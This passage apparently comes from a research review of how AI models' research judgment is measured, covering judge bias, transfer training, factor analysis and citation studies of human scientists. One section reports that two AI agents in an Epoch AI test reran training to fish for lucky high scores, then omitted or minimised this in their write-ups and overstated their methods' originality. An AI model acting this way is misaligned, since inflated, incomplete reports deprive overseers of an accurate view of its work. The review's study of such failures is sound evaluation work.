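Training improved both the results and the behaviour associated with good research, as we would expect if both depended on a single ability. But the judge's labels are not fully independent of the results, so this is weaker evidence for a single ability than it first appears.

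### Labels from a judge that knew the result

GPT-5.5 read each pair of logs twice, first without the final results and then with the results and its earlier assessment. All the percentages in the behaviour table come from the second reading.

These labels are therefore open to outcome bias. If the judge had seen the final result, it might describe an experiment as a decisive test in a successful project and a similar experiment as a minor variation in a failed one. The label for reasonable risks can't count as evidence separate from the final result, because a risk has to improve that result to receive the label.

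Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole change. Suppose training had no effect on how often agents ran tests to distinguish ideas, but the judge was twice as likely to notice such a test in the winner's log as in the loser's. Given how often the trained agent won, the judge would then find these tests in about 4 percentage points more of the trained agent's logs than the untrained agent's, but the reported difference was 11 points. On the cause-finding tasks, many pairs ended with the same score, yet the judge found tests of specific uncertain links in 55 percent of the trained agent's logs and 34 percent of the untrained agent's.

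The trained agent may have made more decisions, which could explain part of the remaining difference. Each behaviour counts if it appears at least once, so an agent that makes more decisions has more chances to show it. On the equation tasks, the software made the trained agent continue after an incomplete step in 57 projects and the untrained agent in 17.

In the first pass on the neural-network tasks, the judge didn't see the final results. It preferred the untrained agent's research process in 53 pairs and the trained agent's in 45, but the trained agent won 55 of the 100 pairs on the final test. Both margins are small enough to be chance, so this isn't good evidence that better research led to worse results. It also doesn't support the claim that the trained agent won because it did better research. Even the first pass wasn't completely blind, since the judge could see the scores that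 the agents received as they worked.

The same behaviour can also have different effects in different agents. On the equation tasks, logs in which the trained agent changed the form of its solution did better than their counterparts 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the untrained agent. These percentages come from only 27 and 36 logs, respectively, but they suggest that the timing of a change matters as well as whether the agent makes one.

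In two of the physics projects, the logs show the trained agent continuing to gather evidence, but its final scores were very different. In one, it varied a single property of a particle to decide between two possible laws, found the right one and got a perfect score. In the other, it found the correct law early and had little left to learn, but it used up its remaining experiments trying to improve the visible score and ended with almost zero. Samanta and colleagues accordingly call their behavioural analysis descriptive and don't claim that any single behaviour caused the better results.

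Kirgis and colleagues' explanations have a similar weakness. They searched the logs for reasons the papers had failed, but had no successful papers from the same agents for comparison. If successful projects also contain quick rejections and small tests, these behaviours may not explain the failures. An evaluator could reduce the problem by cutting off each log at the point of decision, removing later scores, and mixing successful and failed projects before anyone assigns labels.

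### Final results that overstate the work

Sometimes the log is more trustworthy than the reported result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their methods with one from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), in which a model learns from detailed feedback on its own attempts. Neither agent had seen that paper or could search the internet.

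GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents reported better results than these because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. For example, if the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even when the method does nothing.

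The logs show that both agents knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described their purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both agents also made their methods sound more original than they were. An expert who rated the agents' judgment from the write-ups alone would probably have overrated it.

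GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Pressure to raise a fixed score may explain the difference, but the tasks and instructions also differed in other ways. One log isn't enough to predict how a model will handle disappointing results elsewhere.

The human method is a demanding comparison because Epoch chose one that was already known to work. Most researchers with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The result also depends on more than coming up with the right idea. Fable 5 didn't match the original score even when Epoch gave it the paper's text, and neither did GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the paper in training.

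Fable 5.1 began to implement the human researchers' method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. The value of an abandoned direction is rarely known, but here the researchers had already made the method work. Stopping may still not have been the agent's main mistake. If its implementation had a fault, repeated failures were a sensible reason to drop the method, unless a quick check would have found the fault first.

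## Training experiments on whether judgment carries over to new tasks

If research judgment is one ability, a model trained to judge well in one setting should also improve in others, but if it is several abilities, the gains should be mostly limited to tasks similar to the training task.

Differences in size, family or original training data can explain correlations between different models' scores. Training experiments rule out these explanations by testing the same model before and after training. Showing models examples of experts' preferences didn't reliably improve their judgment on TASTE, so the experiments need actual training.

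A model that improves on a new test may have better judgment, but it may also have learned to handle the question format, become more capable in general, or picked up a cue that earns points under both answer keys. If it doesn't improve, a general ability may still exist, because the model may have learned only the quirks of one answer key. The most informative tests therefore change the field, the kind of decision and the answer key. MIRA improved slightly on a kind of task left out of its decision training, but the task called for the same kind of decision.

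### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 training pairs from preprints published through 2024. The papers in each pair matched in subfield and date, and the less-cited paper had at least 8 fewer citations and at least 30 percent fewer than the other. A judge model read the titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing and predicted which paper had more citations. It made eight attempts at each pair, and the training reinforced the attempts that ended in the right answer.

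The table shows results for two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Answers again counted as correct only if they were right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Pairs | 4 billion parameters, before → after | 30 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, held-out papers | 1,000 | 58.1 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 64.7 → 80.9 | 71.7 → 83.1 |
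| Peer-review scores | 611 | 65.3 → 79.4 | 76.8 → 88.5 |
| Online attention | 599 | 70.5 → 82.6 | 78.1 → 86.3 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 53.1 → 56.3 | 65.0 → 70.6 |

Both models gained about 12 points even on papers published after their own release, so memory of citation counts doesn't explain the gains on 2025 papers. The models didn't become more capable in general either, since both lost half a point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The gains in biology are only five and nine pairs, so they could easily be chance.

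Some of the improvement probably comes from learning the format. The smallest model in the study scored 1.6 percent on the peer-review pairs before training and 73.7 percent afterwards. The first score means it nearly always chose the same position, regardless of which paper was there. Larger models may have gained in the same way. If the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same answer in both orders on 75 percent of the pairs before training and 91 percent afterwards, and 87 percent of those consistent answers were right at both stages, its score would rise from 65 to 79 percent without any improvement in judgment.

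Transfer between fields was partial. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger model only on computer science, it gained 6.5 points in physics, 3.4 in mathematics and 7.2 in a group of other fields, compared with 16.8, 9.8 and 13.5 points when they trained it on all fields. Across both model sizes, training only on computer science produced between a third and three fifths of the all-field gain in the other fields. The computer science set was only about a tenth as large, which may explain part of the shortfall. However, the larger model still gained 9.3 points in computer science, compared with 10.1 from training on all fields, so the amount of data probably wasn't the main cause.

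### From judging to proposing

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train two other models to propose ideas. Each proposer read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote eight follow-up ideas in the same format. The judge compared every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

After training, the smaller proposer's ideas beat those of its untrained version 76.5 percent of the time, and the larger proposer's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5 percent of the time. The results were almost the same for source papers published after the training period. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) chose the winners by majority vote.

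These win rates aren't evidence that learning to judge makes a model better at proposing, because the judge and the proposers are separate models and the proposers trained directly on proposing. In Sourbut's terms, a food critic coached a chef, which doesn't tell us whether the critic can cook. A direct test would have the judge itself propose ideas before and after it learned to judge.

It is also unclear whether the ideas got better or only more likely to be preferred by language models. The three evaluators received the same prompt as the judge, which asks which of two papers has more citations. Their majority vote is right for 84.4 percent of pairs of real papers, but nobody had carried out the proposed ideas. The abstracts describe successful results anyway, and one winning abstract reports improvements in mathematics, coding and science. The evaluators' reasons included that one idea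 was "better-branded" and that another used "trending" methods.

Most of the larger proposer's advantage didn't depend on citations. When an untrained model was the judge, the proposer still won 73.0 percent of its comparisons, so learning from citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 points on the later papers.

*TIGER* offers evidence on whether ideas that please one judge also please others. Three language models and two PhD researchers rated the same 2,000 ideas, and a separate judge was trained on each rater's scores. The judge trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered pairs of ideas the same way as Gemini 3.7 Flash 91 percent of the time, but it agreed with the two researchers only 54 and 46 percent of the time. Judges trained on one researcher's ratings agreed with the other researcher about 75 percent of the time. Two researchers are a very small sample, but a proposer could score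 well with several language models without its ideas appealing to people.

The two researchers also each compared ideas from a proposer trained on their own preferences with ideas from GPT-4.1. One chose the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, which is compatible with no preference. *TIGER* had another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that a proposer couldn't raise its reward with persuasive wording. The judge in Tong and colleagues read the ideas as the proposer wrote them.

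### Research pitches in the social sciences

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journal prestige as the answer key. They sorted 19 management journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited) and took 30 recent articles from each tier. A language model turned each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal. Evaluators had to name the article's tier from the pitch.

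| Evaluator | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 off-the-shelf reasoning models, average | 31.1% |
| Best off-the-shelf model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, average | 36.2% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four models trained on 4,479 other pitches | 55.0–59.2% |

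The majority votes leave out ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches from the editors' vote. About three editors rated each pitch, so more raters might have improved the editors' vote. But the junior researchers' vote was no better with about 21 raters per pitch.

The off-the-shelf models did badly partly because they had trouble with the tier labels. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches was better, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3 percent of the time. Training on tiers raised GPT-4.1's score on these pairs from 76.0 to 84.3 percent, compared with a gain of roughly 30 points on the tier test. Much of the trained models' lead therefore came from learning where the boundaries between tiers fall.

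Gong and colleagues also tested the management-trained models on pitches from seven other social sciences. Average accuracy was 32.4 to 37.9 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the best model trained in each field. For the three models with a published baseline in every field, management training produced only 15 to 22 percent of the gain that came from training in the field itself. Three of the four management-trained models performed at chance in public administration, arguably one of the fields closest to management.

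This fits Sourbut's view that taste is specific to a domain. However, in every new field, the management-trained models put too many pitches in the strong tier and too few in the limited tier. Some of the failure may therefore come from tier boundaries that differ between fields, and comparing pairs of pitches instead would remove that problem.

### Popularity, prestige and presentation

Even successful transfer could come from something other than research judgment. Citations, journal tiers and review scores all partly reflect how popular a topic is and how well the paper presents its work. A model that learned to recognise a fashionable topic or a polished abstract would improve on all three measures without getting better at choosing what to research.

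The trained judge does use such cues. For one pair of papers, it correctly predicted that Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 would get more citations than a paper on extracting information from text, and its reasoning mentioned the influence of Google's brand. Brand influence is a sensible cue for predicting citations, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two experiments.

Tong and colleagues used two sets of controlled pairs to test how much these cues matter. In one, both papers shared an author, a subfield and a publication quarter. In the other, the papers had similar content according to a program that compares texts. The judges still gained 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so fame and broad topic can't explain the whole gain. But the judges read abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results. They may have partly learned to recognise impressive findings, which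 don't exist yet when a researcher chooses a direction.

The tests with other answer keys were easier than they look. Each peer-review pair matched a submission rated in the top tenth with one rated in the bottom tenth, and the median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The pairing was random, so the papers could also differ in topic. Online attention is itself a measure of popularity.

Topic is an even more plausible shortcut in the social sciences because many of the journals specialise. In psychology, where the best trained model reached 85.5 percent, the strong tier includes *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, the fair tier includes *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the limited tier includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could get many of these pitches right by recognising the subject and remembering the tier that goes with it.

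The errors in economics show a similar pattern. The best economics model was right 97 percent of the time when it put a pitch in the fair tier and 91 percent when it chose the limited tier. These two tiers include journals on health, agricultural and cultural economics. The model was right only 64 percent of the time when it chose the exceptional tier, which consists of five general journals, and 48 percent when it chose the strong tier.

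Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would do better than chance, since their pretraining data probably included text about journal rankings. But training can teach a model which tier this benchmark gives to pitches about happiness, information an untrained model lacks. Shortening the pitches to 40–60 words lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, while GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. This suggests that the larger model didn't depend much on elaborate framing, but a short pitch still reveals its topic.

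Measured results are a better basis for grading judgment here, because fashionable ideas don't automatically do well on benchmarks. Mule and colleagues trained models on ideas about language processing and tested them on 705 pairs of ideas from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. A different language model wrote the descriptions of the test ideas, so familiar wording was less likely to help. They report that the skill transferred and held up under paraphrasing and under checks for a preference for longer or more recent ideas.

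An inexpensive next step would be to test the citation-trained judge on the pairs that Mule and colleagues or Wen and colleagues built from benchmark results. If training on citations also improved its predictions of experimental results, popularity would be a much less likely explanation.

### A stronger test

All of these experiments test models on choices between written ideas. A stronger test would be to train a model to choose between proposals and then measure how well it decides when to abandon a failing experiment.

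An evaluator could train one copy of a model to pick which of two proposals led to better results, using descriptions that omit those results. A second copy would train on the same number of pairs from a different task, such as picking which of two code changes is correct, to control for practice with the format and for general improvement. Each copy would then decide what an agent should do next after its experiments have started to fail, while the same separate program writes and runs the code for both.

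The evaluator would also need to know which approaches deserved more time. If the experiments were short, they could pause a project after several failures and run it many times from that point, both with the old approach and with a new one. The score should penalize stopping too early as well as continuing too long. Otherwise, a copy that had only become more pessimistic could appear to have better judgment because it abandons everything sooner. The evaluator would need about 360 paused projects per copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent correct decisions.

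Pan and colleagues' detour questions, in which an agent's first approach failed and a second one worked, could serve as a first version that takes fewer resources. They would also need cases where persisting with the first approach eventually worked, because otherwise a model could do well by always preferring to switch.

If the copy trained on proposals made better stopping decisions than the control, a shared ability would be the most likely reason, because learning to favor popular topics or polished abstracts would help little in deciding when to stop. If it did no better, the evaluator would have to test it on proposals from new fields, with a different answer key, to check whether the training had improved its judgment of proposals at all. If it passed that test, its failure to make better stopping decisions would be good evidence that the two skills are separate.

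## Whether judgment scores differ from general capability across models

Apart from training experiments, most evidence on research judgment compares different models, and newer models do better at almost everything. Two judgment tests could therefore rank thirty models in nearly the same order even if general capability is the only thing both tests measure.

### What factor analysis does

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out how many underlying dimensions account for the correlations among a set of tests. In the AI version, the benchmarks are the test items and the models are the test-takers. In the simplest case, a single factor g, usually interpreted as general capability, accounts for all the correlations:

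score on test j = (loading of test j × g) + a part specific to test j

When variables are standardized, a test's loading on general capability (g) is its correlation with g. If two tests share only g, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two judgment tests with loadings of 0.7 would then correlate at 0.49. General capability alone can therefore produce a correlation that looks like respectable evidence of convergent validity.

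To check whether they share anything else, an evaluator can compute a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly tests A and B correlate among models with the same general capability:

partial r = (r_AB − r_Ag × r_Bg) / √((1 − r_Ag²) × (1 − r_Bg²))

Suppose two judgment measures, A and B, correlate 0.56 with each other. If each correlates 0.7 with general capability (g), their partial correlation controlling for g is only 0.14. If each correlates 0.4 with g, the partial correlation is 0.48, so a trait separate from g could explain much more of the relationship between A and B.

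### Evidence for one factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of about 0.7 between two judgment tests would therefore be no higher than is typical for benchmarks in different categories.

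Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI points out that models released many years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

### Evidence for more than one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after removing the largest dimension, which captured about half the variance in its data. A second dimension was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The dimension may therefore reflect one developer's priorities more than a natural division between abilities.

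*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes two earlier studies that found more factors. One found three among 29 models and 27 tasks, and the other found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The second study kept any factor that accounted for more variance than a single average test. This rule is lenient when there are nearly as many tests as models. With random scores for 60 models on 44 tests, it would keep well over a dozen factors.

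The number of factors may also change over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models brought more specialisation. However, the later group contained only four models. With so few, the largest dimension would account for roughly 60 percent of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, so the 64 percent figure is weak evidence of how general capability is structured.

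### Removing the effect of model size

A large general factor may partly reflect model size, as Kearns found on a leaderboard of open models. Psychologists designed standard factor analysis for people, who have nothing equivalent to a parameter count.

One way to control for model size is to predict each model's score from its size and analyse only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained some of the correlation, but much of it remained after controlling for size.

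Kearns also proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size affects its capabilities, and those capabilities then affect its test scores, with some measurement error. This approach removed the dominant factor that had stood in for size and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a method that extracts capabilities without allowing for measurement error.

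With the two steps, an evaluator could test whether some models have better research judgment than their size predicts. But developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so the evaluator would need a substitute such as release date.

### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

Zhu used release date in this way to study whether economic benchmarks measure anything distinct from general test-taking ability. These benchmarks are meant to represent paid professional work and multi-step tasks that require software tools. The same design applies to tests of research judgment.

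The data came from a leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. The data covered 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The main analyses used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds before looking at the scores.

The date adjustment replaces each benchmark score with its difference from the score predicted by the model's release date. For example, if models released in June typically score 60 and one scores 68, the analysis uses only the 8-point difference. Before the adjustment, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share fell to 59.6 percent.

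The fall was 14.9 points, just short of the 15-point threshold, so Zhu reports that the hypothesis failed. This narrow miss matters less than the uncertainty in the estimate, since the 95 percent interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

**The structural test** was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu kept a factor only if it accounted for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. This variance is the factor's eigenvalue, measured in units of one average benchmark. Before the date adjustment, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the random level of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its random level of 1.57. After the adjustment, again only one factor met this criterion, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

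When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. A difficult coding benchmark (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also loaded mainly on it, both more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks (0.54 and 0.50), so the factor doesn't isolate economic work very well.

The predictive test leaves out one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Zhu compared predictions based on a single average of the eleven with those based on three factors. The average explained 77 percent of the variance in the held-out scores, and the three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement was statistically significant for the four economic benchmarks together and for three of them individually.

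That result came from ridge regression, which fits straight-line relationships while keeping the weights small. A second linear method gave almost the same improvement, but two methods based on decision trees predicted economic scores better from the single average than from the three factors. Decision trees repeatedly split the models into groups, and Zhu suggests that 96 configurations are too few for them to use three factors well. This is plausible, since the tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even with the single average. However, Zhu had not chosen a prediction method in advance, so the support for several factors depends partly on a choice made later.

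The two tests can disagree because a new factor has to account for a lot of variance to pass the structural test, while even a small improvement in prediction can pass the predictive test. But the three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. This suggests that one number doesn't fully describe the models, not that economic benchmarks measure a distinct trait.

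The predictive test was also easier than it might seem, because when Zhu left out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would have been a stronger test.

### Applying the template to research judgment

An evaluator would need scores from the same models on at least three judgment tests that use different methods. One could use expert preferences, another recorded results, and the third decisions made midway through a project, with a separate program writing the code. The evaluator would also need to run each test repeatedly to estimate its reliability.

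The same models would also need scores on comparison traits:

- **General capability**, from a broad set of benchmarks that includes no judgment tests.
- **Implementation skill**, measured by the same methods as judgment where possible, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.
- **Knowledge of the field**, because a model may recognise a good idea from papers it has read.
- **Skill with the format**, such as choosing between two options without being affected by their order.

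The evaluator would then adjust every score for release date and compute the partial correlations between judgment tests. The evaluator would need roughly 90 unrelated models for an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, or about 30 for a partial correlation of 0.5. TASTE covered 19 models, many of them from the same families.

The structural test needs more care because it could easily miss a real judgment factor. Suppose a battery has nine ordinary benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 on g and three judgment tests. Half the variance in each judgment test comes from g, and the other half comes from a separate judgment trait that all three share, with no measurement error. Even in this very favourable case, the second eigenvalue would be only about 1.2, so the judgment factor would fail the random-data rule in a study of Zhu's size, where the threshold was 1.57.

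A better structural test would compare two statistical models that the evaluator specifies in advance, one with only a general factor and one that adds a judgment factor. Zhu recommends this kind of confirmatory analysis on new data for the economic factor.

The predictive test also needs to change. Three factors predicted scores better than one on almost every benchmark in Zhu's data, so finding the same for judgment scores would not be enough. The evaluator could instead predict scores on one judgment test from general capability and the comparison traits, then check whether adding the other judgment tests improves the prediction. If it does, the judgment tests share something that the comparison traits don't capture.

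However, if developers have steadily improved their models' research judgment, release date will account for part of that improvement, and adjusting for date will remove it from the scores. The adjusted scores show only whether some models have better judgment than others released at about the same time.

### Judgment scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

No published study reports all the scores this design requires, but a rough comparison is possible for a few models. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, giving more weight to those that distinguish best between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150.

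The table compares the Epoch AI scores with two sets of published judgment scores. The rank correlations were calculated for this reference. The first two rows use scores from *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, which tests whether models pick the next step that a paper's authors recommended. The last two use scores from Gao and colleagues, who asked models to rate papers without using tools and scored the ratings against an index based largely on citations and prestige.

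| Judgment score | Models | Rank correlation with ECI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' choice, two options | 7 | 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| Authors' choice, three options | 7 | 0.11 | −0.70 to 0.80 |
| Paper ratings, scored partly on rank order | 5 | 0.70 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| Paper ratings, scored on size of error | 5 | −0.10 | −0.90 to 0.86 |

Each pair of rows uses the same models and the same kind of answer key, yet one correlation is strong and the other is close to zero. The last two rows also use the same answers. With so few models, whether judgment appears separate from general capability can depend on the format or the scoring formula.

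GPT-5.2 Pro accounts for most of the difference between the first two rows. It has the highest ECI of the seven models, but it ranks third with two options and last with three. Without it, the correlations are 0.94 and 0.77. In the three-option version, it chose the last option in 62 of 105 answers, although the authors' direction was last in only 18. Its low score therefore more likely reflects a preference for the last position than poor research judgment. Trehan and Chopra adopted the two-option format because of this kind of bias.

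The correlation of 0.85 is the most trustworthy of the four, but it is still fragile:

- **Release date:** The seven models came out within about five months of one another, but the newer ones still tended to score higher on both measures. Adjusting the rank correlation for release date lowers it to 0.65, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.96.
- **Choice of index:** The Decoder reports that another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, placed Claude Opus 4.5 just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while ECI has them the other way round. Placing Opus 4.5 above both Gemini models would lower the correlation to 0.67.
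- **Model version:** Trehan and Chopra tested the reasoning version of Qwen3 Max, while the ECI score is for the standard version. Without this model, the correlation is 0.81.

Scores on Anthropic's hindsight test also seem to rise with general capability. They increased from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 to 4.7, as did the models' ECI scores (149.6, 155.6 and 156.3). But these are three successive versions from one developer, so almost any skill that improved with each release would show the same pattern.

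### A distinct trait or an unreliable test

A weak correlation between judgment scores and general capability could mean that research judgment is a separate trait, or that the judgment test is unreliable, since an unreliable test correlates weakly with any other measure.

If a judgment test correlates 0.4 with general capability, judgment may be fairly distinct from general capability, or the two may be closely related and the test unreliable. Assuming the capability index has no error, the attenuation formula implies a true correlation of about 0.45 if the test has a reliability of 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.8 if the test has a reliability of only 0.25.

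A second judgment test with the same reliability could distinguish these explanations. If both tests measure the same trait, their expected correlation is 0.8 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. So if judgment is a distinct trait, judgment tests should correlate weakly with general capability and strongly with each other.

TASTE's weak relationship with general capability fits the second explanation better. Claude Haiku 4.5 (ECI 142.9) scored well above Gemini 3.1 Pro (ECI 155.1), but the spread of TASTE scores is no wider than chance would produce. The scores therefore can't reveal a trait distinct from general capability, even if one exists.

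Scores on the two-option test by Trehan and Chopra also show little sign of a trait distinct from general capability. They correlate 0.65 with scores on the three-option version, which gives a rough estimate of the test's reliability. At that reliability, the highest correlation to expect with any other measure is √0.65, or 0.81. The ordinary correlation between two-option scores and ECI is 0.82, so general capability could account for all the consistent differences between the models on this test, though with only seven models it could also account for much less.

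Repeating a test on the same questions isn't enough to rule out unreliability. In the three-option version, Trehan and Chopra asked the models each question three times with the randomness setting at zero. The models' answers were consistent on anywhere from 46 percent of questions, for Llama 4 Maverick, to 91 percent, for Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that always chose the last option would be perfectly consistent, so evaluators also need to change the order of the options, the questions and preferably the answer key.

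Haznitrama and colleagues show what a distinct trait might look like. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores across the three tests correlated 0.86 with general capability, so the tests as a group added little to a ranking by general capability. But scores on one test, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated only 0.09 with general capability and 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. Because the puzzles correlated so strongly with another measure of the same skill, their low correlation with general capability is probably not due to unreliability.

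That second correlation comes from only six models, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Scores on the puzzles and ARC-AGI 2 may also correlate because some models process images better, rather than because both tests measure abstract reasoning. Research judgment has no comparable result yet, since no test of it has correlated both weakly with general capability and strongly with another measure of judgment.

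A strong correlation between judgment scores and general capability wouldn't prove that they measure the same ability either. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because developers spend money on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

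In the deep world, a developer could expect research judgment to improve along with everything else. In the contingent world, judgment could fall behind if developers stopped training for it, for instance because good training data is scarce for research with hard-to-verify results. Researchers can tell the two worlds apart by training models on one ability and measuring the other, but not by correlating scores across existing models. When Tong and colleagues trained models to predict citations, the models' predictions improved while their general knowledge scores fell slightly. Skill at predicting citations can therefore improve without general capability improving, although it is only a rough substitute for research judgment.

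## Studies of judgment in human researchers and other professionals

Researchers were measuring people's judgment long before AI agents existed, often with hundreds or thousands of people rather than a dozen models. They still disagree about whether it is one trait. Some scientists' papers are cited more than others' throughout their careers, but doctors and job candidates often do well on one task and badly on the next.

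A conference can send the same paper to two committees, as NeurIPS did, but a study of people can't rerun a scientist's career with a different choice of project. Studies of agents don't have this limit, because an evaluator can restart an agent from the same point hundreds of times, or copy it and give each copy a different problem.

### A personal factor in scientists' citations

The best-known evidence for a stable trait comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They studied 2,887 physicists with publication records covering at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication.

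A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. This would happen if every paper's impact came from the same lottery, but then physicists would differ only in how many papers they wrote. The actual differences were larger, so Sinatra and colleagues proposed a model with a personal factor:

citations = Q × p

Q stays the same throughout a scientist's career. The luck factor p changes with each paper and has the same distribution for everyone. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

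Sinatra and colleagues tested whether Q is stable by comparing the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1 percent of them, Q changed no more than it would if their papers were randomly shuffled. Q also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did. However, the main sample includes only people who stayed in physics for decades. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) adds that the model captures differences between people better than changes within a career.

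Luck, p, still matters more than Q for any one paper. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of Q is 0.21 and that of p is 0.93, so Q accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between papers. Two papers by the same physicist would therefore correlate at only about 0.18, and it would take about 18 papers per physicist to measure Q with a reliability of 0.8.

An increase of one standard deviation in Q multiplies a paper's citations by about 1.6. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses a similar factor, roughly 1.5, for research taste. But Q covers everything that consistently raises a scientist's citations, so taste could contribute much less.

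The model can't show how much of Q comes from choosing good projects. Sinatra and colleagues treat that choice as luck. In their model, a scientist picks a project with random potential p and improves on it by the factor Q. But if a physicist consistently picked projects with twice the potential, the calculation would double their Q. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that Q could also reflect education, institution or field, and that the mathematics would be the same.

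### Ability or accumulated advantage

Steady differences can arise even if all scientists start out equal. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, describe a model in which early success breeds later success. After n papers, the expected value of the next one, on a logarithmic scale, is

(c × a + sum of the values so far) / (n + c)

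where a is a starting value that everyone shares and c determines how slowly a scientist's own record takes over. With the variances from the physics data, c is about 4.4. The scientist's record then has about half the weight after four papers and 82 percent after 20, so early luck becomes close to permanent.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that, with matching parameters, this model and the Q-model give every possible set of citation records the same probability, so no statistical test on those records can tell the models apart. Each citation count covers ten years, so the new model, taken literally, makes a paper's success depend on citations that earlier papers may not have received yet. But prizes, grants and early citations could have the same effect as those later citations. Gelastopoulos and colleagues point to a European grant competition in which narrow winners raised about twice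 as much money in later competitions as people who narrowly missed.

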